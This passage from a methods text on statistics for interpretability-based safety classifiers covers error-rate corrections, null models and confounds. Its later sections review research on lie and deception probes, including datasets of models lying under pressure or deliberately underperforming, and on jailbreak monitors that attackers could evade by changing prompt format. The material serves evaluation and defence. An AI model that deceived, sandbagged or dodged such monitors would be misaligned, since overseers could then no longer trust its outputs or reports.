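A researcher can also fix the number of rounds of testing in advance and divide the allowed error rate among them. For example, controlling the family-wise error rate at 0.5% in each of ten rounds limits the total to 5%. This works if each round uses new prompts. It can also work on a single set of prompts if the researcher lists every test that any round might run and corrects for the whole list, because the correction then covers whichever tests the earlier results lead to.

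Online FDR methods do not require the number of tests in advance. The researcher starts with an error budget, spends part of it on every test, and earns some back with each finding. In a method called LORD++, the cut-off for test *t* is

$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

where α is the target FDR, *w*₀ is the starting budget, and τ_j is the number of the test that gave the *j*-th finding. Only earlier findings count. The constants γ add up to 1 and determine how quickly the budget is spent.

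With α = 0.05, *w*₀ = 0.025, and constants of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first two cut-offs are 0.0125 and 0.00625. If neither test succeeds, the third cut-off is 0.0031. If only the second succeeds, that success adds 0.025 to the budget, and half of it goes to the third test, raising its cut-off to 0.0156. If the third test also succeeds, the fourth cut-off is 0.033. In practice, researchers use constants that fall more slowly, so that a long run without findings does not exhaust the budget so soon.

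Robertson and colleagues compared such methods in simulations with 1,000 independent tests. When only 1% of the effects were real, testing without correction gave an FDR of 65%. A fixed budget kept errors low but detected less than 20% of the real effects. LORD++ usually detected substantially more, but fewer than the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which needs all the p-values at once.

In *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, Javanmard and Montanari (2016) proved that a broad class of these methods controls the FDR if the p-values of true nulls are independent of the others. Testing many latents on the same prompts breaks this condition. Zrnic and colleagues developed a version for whole batches that allows positive dependence within a batch, as long as different batches are independent. This fits a search that uses new prompts in every round, though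 the doubts about positive dependence among latents remain.

Every test has to be recorded, including those that fail. This is easier for a software agent, which can log every hypothesis automatically, than for a person who looks at a few plots without noting what they checked.

### Do predictors need a correction?

If the only claim is about prediction, a classifier with sound held-out accuracy does not need a correction for many comparisons. Useless latents add noise to the score, but held-out accuracy already reflects the effect of that noise. A strict correction can make the classifier worse.

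Suppose 100 real latents each separate safe from unsafe prompts by half a standard deviation, and all the latents are independent. A lenient rule selects all 100 along with 900 useless ones, so its false discovery proportion is 90%. Summing the 1,000 latents with equal weights separates the classes by 100 × 0.5/√1,000 = 1.6 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. A strict rule that selects five real latents and no useless ones makes a worse classifier, with a separation of 5 × 0.5/√5 = 1.1 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.79.

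Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, studied data in which useful features are rare and individually weak. They proved that, under some conditions, nearly all the features selected by the best possible cut-off are useless, yet the classifier's error rate approaches zero as the number of features grows. *Resting-State Functional Network Scale Effects and Statistical Significance-Based Feature Selection*, a study of brain-scan classifiers, found that a cut-off of p < 0.05 was too strict for the best accuracy. In one analysis, accuracy was highest with 39 features, the weakest of which had a p-value of 0.162.

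The objection fails when a researcher interprets the features, because 900 of the 1,000 latents in the better classifier are not signs of danger. To list the latents that are, the researcher needs a false discovery rate (FDR) correction or a separate test on fresh prompts.

Controlling the false discovery rate limits false associations, but a real association doesn't show that a latent affects the language model's output, so that claim needs different evidence. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to select latents associated with a model's answers, then switched off individual latents. In an example they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching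 off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 35% to 40%.

Accuracy claims can also require a correction when there are many of them. A researcher who compares two classifiers on 20 categories of harm and reports the two in which the new one is significantly better has run 20 tests. Held-out prompts make each comparison fair, but if the classifiers are equally good, on average one comparison in 20 will still reach p < 0.05.

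## Comparing with shuffled labels, random networks and simple baselines

Corrections for multiple comparisons need a separate p-value for each test, but a whole pipeline produces one score. No formula gives the score that its choices of layer, latents and threshold would produce by chance. Researchers can estimate that score by running the same pipeline on a null model, a version of the data or network with the effect of interest removed. They then compare the result with the original score.

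### Shuffling the labels

The simplest null model keeps the prompts and activations but shuffles the labels:

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real data and record the final score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the pipeline again, including every choice that uses labels.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *B* shuffled runs with scores *T*₁ to *T*_B.
4. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

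If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 runs (the real one and *B* shuffles). Its chance of coming first is 1/(*B* + 1). This is also the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any *B*, but with 20 shuffles, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, if one shuffle matches the real score. With 100, four can match it and p is still just below 0.05.

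Step 2 has to include the feature selection. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and 16,384 random features, the best 32 features gave an AUROC of 0.97 on the prompts used to choose them. If we keep those 32 features and shuffle the labels, the shuffled scores will be around 0.5, and the p-value will be as small as the test allows. But if we select 32 new features after every shuffle, the shuffled scores will also reach about 0.97, so the real score will not be unusual.

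Steps that ignore the labels, such as training an SAE or clustering the prompts, give the same result after a shuffle, so they don't need repeating. With nested cross-validation over ten settings, 100 shuffles add 15,500 runs of the pipeline. Hand-picked clusters cause the same problem here as in cross-validation.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null model comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal in 8,064 small volumes (voxels) during the photographs with the signal at rest.

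At p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even when Bennett and colleagues allowed an error rate of 25%. In the journal version of the study, they also counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had made such a correction. The share was between 60% and 75% in the five journals they checked, and 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session.

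### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study. Besides the result from a single randomised copy of BERT described earlier, the paper reports three experiments that use ten-fold cross-validation to compare a trained language model with 100 randomised ones.

The first used 1,000 sentences and the average activation at each layer of BERT to train linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But they weren't significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, and the test could miss a small improvement.

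The second experiment used 500 sentences, and the task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random networks, and they did so by much less than they beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

For the third, the researchers used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

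Random networks do so well because even random weights give each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence then depends on which words are in it, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. Beating chance is therefore a weak test. It mainly shows that the text contains enough information to predict the label and that the network hasn't removed it.

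Each null model removes something different:

| Null model | What it removes | What a better real result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between prompts and labels | The pipeline found more than chance |
| Network with random weights | Everything the model learned | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the layers learned | The layers add to what the embeddings contain |
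| One block of layers with random weights | What that block learned | That block contributes |
| Partly trained network | What later training added | Later training made the property easier to read |
| Randomly rotated activations | The individual entries, but not distances or angles | The result depends on particular entries or latents |

Rotating the activations is not useful for some pipelines. Rotation preserves the distances between activations, so k-means with the same starting points returns the same clusters, and an ordinary linear probe makes the same predictions. Rotation is informative for a pretrained SAE, because its latents depend on the exact directions of the activations.

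### Random features in place of trained ones

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs, with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
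- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the decoder and the level at which each latent becomes active.

The restricted SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, measured by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict whether it would be active. When a classifier used only the best latent for a concept, accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72. On a test of editing one fact in the model without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 against 0.72.

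These figures make random features look better than they are, because most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version. When a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value, 36% of its squared length can come from training, and the encoder in that version is trained without constraint. For a safety classifier, the frozen encoder is the stricter comparison, since the encoder determines which prompts activate a latent. In one setting, the best latents from the frozen-encoder version had an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder directions therefore still gave about three-quarters of the ordinary SAE's improvement over guessing.

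Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept. Testing on fresh prompts exposes latents that matched a concept only by chance in the original sample, but it doesn't expose these, because a random direction that lies near a concept will still lie near it in new data. A latent can therefore pass a held-out test even if the language model doesn't use it.

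Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. They present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

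A comparison on a practical task favours trained latents more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols. In predicting whether a trial would be completed, 162 SAE features scored 0.76 on one measure of predictive performance, and 162 features from a random dictionary scored 0.71. But about half of the random directions were active on every token, whereas SAE latents are rarely active, so part of the difference may come from the SAE's sparsity rather than the directions it learned.

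Small gaps like these also need comparing with the benchmark's noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard set of SAE tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. He calculated that two single runs must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, where *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores.

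| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Best single latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 for single latents, which would be within the noise if they had run each SAE once on the five-dataset version. But they averaged three training runs, which lowers the noise limit to about 0.02 if retraining adds no noise of its own. The ordinary SAE was therefore probably slightly better.

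Some benchmarks are systematically wrong as well as noisy. Targeted probe perturbation removes latents and checks whether this harms the probe for one concept more than the probes for others. When Chanin removed 500 latents, an SAE's score fell the longer it trained. On artificial data, a benchmark for removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, and several benchmarks ranked a different design first for each seed. Tests with single latents were more reliable, since their scores usually rose with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data.

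### Random gene sets that predict survival

Cancer researchers have long used random features of this kind to check claims about particular genes. A common argument was that a process in cells matters in cancer because the activity of a set of genes reflecting that process predicts how long patients survive. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this argument on data from 295 patients. They first tried three gene sets with no plausible connection to cancer, including one for how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, and found that all three predicted survival.

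They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant at p < 0.05.

Most of this comes from one variable, the rate at which the tumour's cells divide. It predicts survival, and 58% of the measured genes correlate with it. Combining many genes turns a weak correlation into a strong one. If 100 genes each have a correlation of 0.2 with cell division and are otherwise unrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.90 with it. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for cell division, the published and random gene sets both lost almost all their predictive power. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature didn't remove the influence of cell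 division, because so many other genes carried the same information.

Prompt length could have the same effect on latents if the pipeline, like Fang and colleagues', takes each latent's highest value over all tokens. A latent that is active on a random 1% of tokens will be active at least once in 10% of 10-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts. If the unsafe prompts in a dataset are longer, most random sets of 32 latents will predict the label. Before claiming that 32 particular latents are special, a researcher should therefore compare them with random sets of 32.

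*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues, in reply to Venet and colleagues, that a real signature predicts in a specified direction and works in several independent groups of patients, while random ones fail. It estimates that requiring a direction would halve the number of random successes, or quarter it for signatures that combine genes expected to rise with genes expected to fall. But 77% of one large collection of random sets were significant, and a quarter of that is 19%, nearly four times the 5% that a valid test allows. Testing on independent patients catches signatures fitted to noise, but not those that track cell division, because cell division predicts survival in those patients too. When Venet and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second group, again no more than 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random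 sets.

If researchers used the labels to select features, they should put the random sets through the same selection. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* does this for a signature of 36 genes selected from a pool of 225. The researchers drew over five million random pools of the same size and processed each in the same way. Only 1,138 of the resulting signatures predicted outcomes in all three validation groups of patients, and none of these did so in a fourth group after correction for multiple comparisons. Random signatures evidently succeed much less often in these data than in breast cancer data, so researchers have to measure their success rate separately for each dataset.

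### What a useful detector still has to beat

Venet and colleagues stress that their results don't address whether a signature is clinically useful, because a marker can be accurate without explaining the disease. The same objection applies to safety classifiers, since an engineer whose probe catches dangerous requests may not care that a probe on a random network would catch as many.

This is a fair objection to treating random networks as a test of usefulness. But if a random network does equally well, the words alone may be enough, and a simpler classifier could then replace the one built on activations. Researchers who claim only that a detector is useful therefore still have to show that it beats simple alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that measures of usefulness can mislead if researchers report them without a null model or an estimate of uncertainty.

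The first baseline for a classifier built on SAE latents is a plain linear probe on the same activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they chose the ordinary method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them also didn't improve the average when training data were scarce or one class was rare.

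An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still help a probe learn from few examples if the right concept were already a single latent, and earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the SAE probe beat the ordinary probe on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probe use the highest value of each latent over all tokens raised its share to 19.6%. When the ordinary probe could also use all tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

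A text-only classifier is a harder test for any probe, since it uses no activations. The usual version counts words and short phrases, gives less weight to those that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler word-count method to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% on most datasets, while probes on activations exceeded 98%. The two methods may rely on different things, but these datasets give little reason to prefer the probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise found that word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks. For sentiment, activations did better by 13 percentage points.

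Activations can add much more on harder cases. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) looked for unsafe items that existing safety classifiers had missed. A probe on the classifiers' internal states caught between 29% and 81% of them, depending on the classifier and dataset, while a text-only version caught between 7% and 56%. The text-only version was at least 21.6 percentage points behind in all six comparisons. The paper tuned the probe's penalty on large weights but left the text-only version's at its default. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller, but tuning one setting is unlikely to close it.

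The comparison also depends on when the activations are recorded. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, probes were only modestly better than a text-only classifier before the model had reasoned about its decision, but substantially better afterwards. However, the text classifier received only the prompt, and one that also received the written reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

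Prompt length is easy to test as a baseline. One baseline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses only simple counts, such as the number of characters, words and digits in a question. The paper reports each probe's margin over the strongest baseline, and the candidates include always predicting the more common class. If always answering "safe" is 90% accurate and a text classifier reaches 94%, a probe with 95% accuracy beats the strongest baseline by one percentage point.

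The probe and the text classifier should be trained and tested on the same prompts, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which fits its text-only classifiers on the same eight folds as its probes. The certainty of the difference between them then depends on how many prompts they disagree on. Suppose the probe gets 950 of 1,000 independent prompts right and the text classifier gets 930. If they disagree on 60 prompts, the probe is right on 40 and the text classifier on 20. If the two were equally accurate, the difference would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, so a difference of 20 is fairly strong evidence that the probe is better (p ≈ 0.01). If they disagree on 120 prompts, the split is 70 to 50, the standard deviation is about 11, and the same difference of 20 could more easily be chance (p ≈ 0.07).

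## Confounds, new data sources and what the score measures

When researchers split a dataset at random, any confound ends up in both the training and test sets. Suppose 90% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones ask the model to play a role. A classifier that detects only role-play will be right on about 90% of the prompts in each set. Testing on more prompts from the same dataset makes this figure more precise but doesn't lower it. If a new source has role-play in half of its safe prompts and half of its unsafe ones, the same classifier will do no better than guessing there.

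To expose a confound, researchers need test data in which it relates to the label differently than in the training data. They can use data from another source, where the relationship will probably be different, or construct examples in which they know it is.

### Planted distractors

An early warning came from methods that look for a language model's knowledge without using labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this loss small:

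$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced CCS, argues that few features other than knowledge would behave this way.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. For example, if *h* is 1 for questions that contain the letter q and 0 for the rest, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

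The experiment tested whether methods could separate positive from negative film reviews using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Either "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each prompt at random. Without these words, CCS, k-means with two clusters and principal component analysis all separated the reviews correctly. With them, accuracy fell to 50%. K-means and principal component analysis separated the prompts by which word had been added, and so did CCS for many of its random seeds. These clusters are real groups and would reappear in a new sample, but they are unrelated to whether a review is positive.

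In a more natural version, the prompt included a character called Alice, whose opinion was again chosen at random. All three methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may simply have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

Another experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies. K-means was less affected and still mostly gave the right answer. Even without a planted opinion, accuracy on a set of common misconceptions depended on whether the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally.

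A probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments. But the random words and Alice's stated opinions were unrelated to the correct answer, so training with labels could keep the probe from relying on them. In a safety dataset, the most prominent feature often correlates with the label, and then labels do much less to prevent the probe from relying on that feature.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated this kind of test with a wider range of methods and more realistic data. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also used politicians' statements whose accuracy was unrelated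 to their political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all methods still sorted the statements more by politics than by accuracy. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Leaving out a source

Researchers can test for confounds they haven't thought of by leaving a whole group of examples out of training and testing on it. This is a grouped split in which the groups are broad:

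| Left out of training | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One published collection of jailbreaks | The classifier doesn't depend on that collection's format |
| Topic | All prompts about weapons | It doesn't depend on that topic's vocabulary |
| Model | All responses written by one model | It doesn't depend on one model's style |
| Behaviour | All cases of deliberate underperformance | It covers a kind of misconduct it hasn't seen |

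Holding out a model is harder when the classifier reads activations, because two models usually have different activations for the same text. One option is to run text written by the held-out model through the monitored model. Another is to repeat the whole pipeline on a second model, but this tests the method rather than the finished classifier.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied leave-one-source-out testing to linear probes that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could often predict the label by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained on SAE latents identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts.

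For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset that was half malicious, but by only 1.2 points on another. Harmless prompts should also be tested this way, since the false-positive rate on emails from the Enron archive rose from about 1% to 17%. The ETH Zürich clustering detector also did worse on harmless data from a new source.

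Part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated AUROC. AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, so he pooled the scores of 17 probes, each trained with a different dataset held out. Their scores may not be on the same scale, and he found that the best threshold varied widely between them. A monitor with a single threshold would have the same problem, so the drop still matters in practice.

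To find latents that depend on a single dataset, Fomin compared each latent's weight before and after leaving out each dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of latent *j* with all the data, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset *i*. If the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, *r* is at most 0.125. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had an *r* of 0.5 or less on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

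Removing the 14 suspect latents from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried the same information. Fomin also tried seven general remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, and none came close to closing the gap. The directions that identify the dataset partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing the dataset directions also damages the attack directions.

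This test covers only the differences between the chosen datasets. If all of them came from the same few templates, leaving one out would be too easy a test. Fomin also compares it with leaving out entire attack categories, which removes several related datasets at once. Neither test measures resistance to an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

### Changing only the confound

A new data source differs from the old ones in many ways at once, so a lower score doesn't show which difference caused the drop. A paired test changes a single property of each example without changing the correct label. Comparing each prompt with its changed version rules out differences in topic or source as explanations.

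David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how typing errors affect a probe trained on the last token of the user's message. They made about three small changes to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the changes. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a researcher who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

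A typing error changes activations most at the token where it occurs, and its effect fades within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations there, which reduced the loss from typing errors from 12.0 points to 0.6. But a probe that tolerates typing errors may still be sensitive to other changes. Even before they added any errors, the AUROC of their five probe designs was only 0.81 to 0.92 when they held out whole datasets.

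Lie detectors have a more serious problem with confounds, because researchers often produce the lies by telling the model to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions while playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared the false answers with true ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. They first placed each answer after the system prompt that had produced it, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

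They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a possible confound. One tests compliance with instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is true but doesn't follow the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but does. The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
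|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests. For example, it scored 0.196 with different prompts.

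An AUROC near zero is more informative than one near 0.5, because a probe that detected neither truth nor compliance would score about 0.5. A probe that scores 0.03 almost always ranks false answers that follow the instructions above true answers that violate them. In these probes' training data, true answers usually followed the instructions too.

A probe can pass such a test and still be affected by the confound. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for a true answer and 2 for an obedient one. It passes because "(13)", which is true but disobedient, gets 3 points, while "[11]", which is false but obedient, gets 2. A researcher can measure the effects of truth and obedience separately by also testing the other two combinations, "[13]" and "(11)", which get 5 and 0 points. Comparing all four scores shows that obedience adds 2 points whether the answer is true or false.

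Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on examples in which truth conflicts with obedience, so its perfect score on the test of that conflict is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because those answers weren't in its training data. The researchers expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

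*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related confound, whether a statement is what the user expects. Users normally expect true statements, but the paper reverses this by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these reversed examples and on lies told to please the user.

### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

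Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how well deception probes transfer between behaviours. They used ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, including lies told under pressure and deliberate underperformance. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard probe, trained on simple facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. They then trained probes with many other pairs of instructions, and the one that did best on 150 validation examples averaged 0.721.

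The high scores within each dataset show only that the activations contain enough information to predict that dataset's labels. Each dataset may have its own confound, so a probe may score well without detecting deception, and the ten datasets may not share a signal of deception.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues treat a falsehood told in character as a lie, because it can mislead a user regardless of why it was told. Natarajan and colleagues treat a probe's flag on harmless role-play as a false alarm. The same flag can be correct under one definition and wrong under the other, so researchers have to define deception before they choose test data.

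Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, system prompts told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on this dataset, but on a dataset of answers that contradict the model's beliefs, their AUROCs ranged from 0.147 to 0.753.

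In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly, so the probes could be tested separately on lies and correct answers. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 when the deceptive examples contained real lies and 0.999 when they contained correct answers. For the 27B model, the corresponding values were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes therefore detect that the model was told to lie, whether or not it did. Kumar notes that they could still be detecting an internal intention to deceive, but recognition of the prompt explains the result equally well.

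When Kumar considered every layer of the 4B model, the best one was typically layer 6 of 34, although this varied greatly between resampled datasets. The model has done little processing by then, so a high score there also suggests that the probe may be reading the system prompt. For the main results, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers to avoid this confound. But later layers can still carry information about the prompt, so excluding the early layers makes the confound less obvious but doesn't remove it. Removing it would require honest and deceptive answers given under the same system prompt.

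Kumar also told the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, and the 27B probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the training data gave 0.983 on the other four, which Kumar presents as a recovery from total failure. But the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the probe trained there without any styles already averaged about 0.92. Training on varied styles therefore accounts for only about 0.06 of the roughly 0.5 improvement on unseen styles.

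### Predicting behaviour and changing it

A probe can predict a model's behaviour from a latent that doesn't affect that behaviour. Suppose two numbers in an activation are equal on every natural prompt, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output just as well, but changing only the first doesn't change the output.

Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this in October 2026. Scores for discovering features, such as correlations and probe weights, depend only on activations that occur on ordinary prompts. Switching off or boosting a latent can produce activations that never occur on those prompts. Two models could behave identically on all ordinary prompts, and so have identical discovery scores, yet respond differently to switching off or boosting the same latent. So without further assumptions, the scores can't determine the size of the effect or even its sign.

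They then switched off single latents in four language models and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely. The tasks were simple, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They predicted the direction of each change in two ways, with a linear probe and with the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. Where switching off the latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%.

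Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, which helps explain why the second range is below chance. Their probe read only the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones, so the prediction was often zero. The gradient was accurate for small changes but usually failed when they pushed a latent to five times its highest observed activation.

A monitor that only reads activations doesn't need evidence about interventions. A latent can help flag dangerous requests even if changing it wouldn't change the model's behavior, just as a barometer helps forecast storms although moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Evidence about interventions is needed when someone wants to switch off a latent to make the model safer, or claims that the latent causes the model to comply.

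Evidence about confounds is needed more often. A monitor can rely on prompt format as long as dangerous requests keep arriving in that format, but an attacker can easily change it. Kumar's probes might help detect that someone has instructed a model to deceive, but their scores are no reason to expect them to detect a model that lies without being told to.

### When the new source becomes a validation set

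If a researcher tests several probes on a new source and keeps the best, the new source has become a validation set. Natarajan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.797, which they present as a ceiling, when they choose the best specialised probe for each dataset using the same examples to choose it and to score it. On each of the ten datasets, at least one of the 16 specialised probes beat the standard one, but this would happen about 55% of the time even if all 17 probes were equally good.

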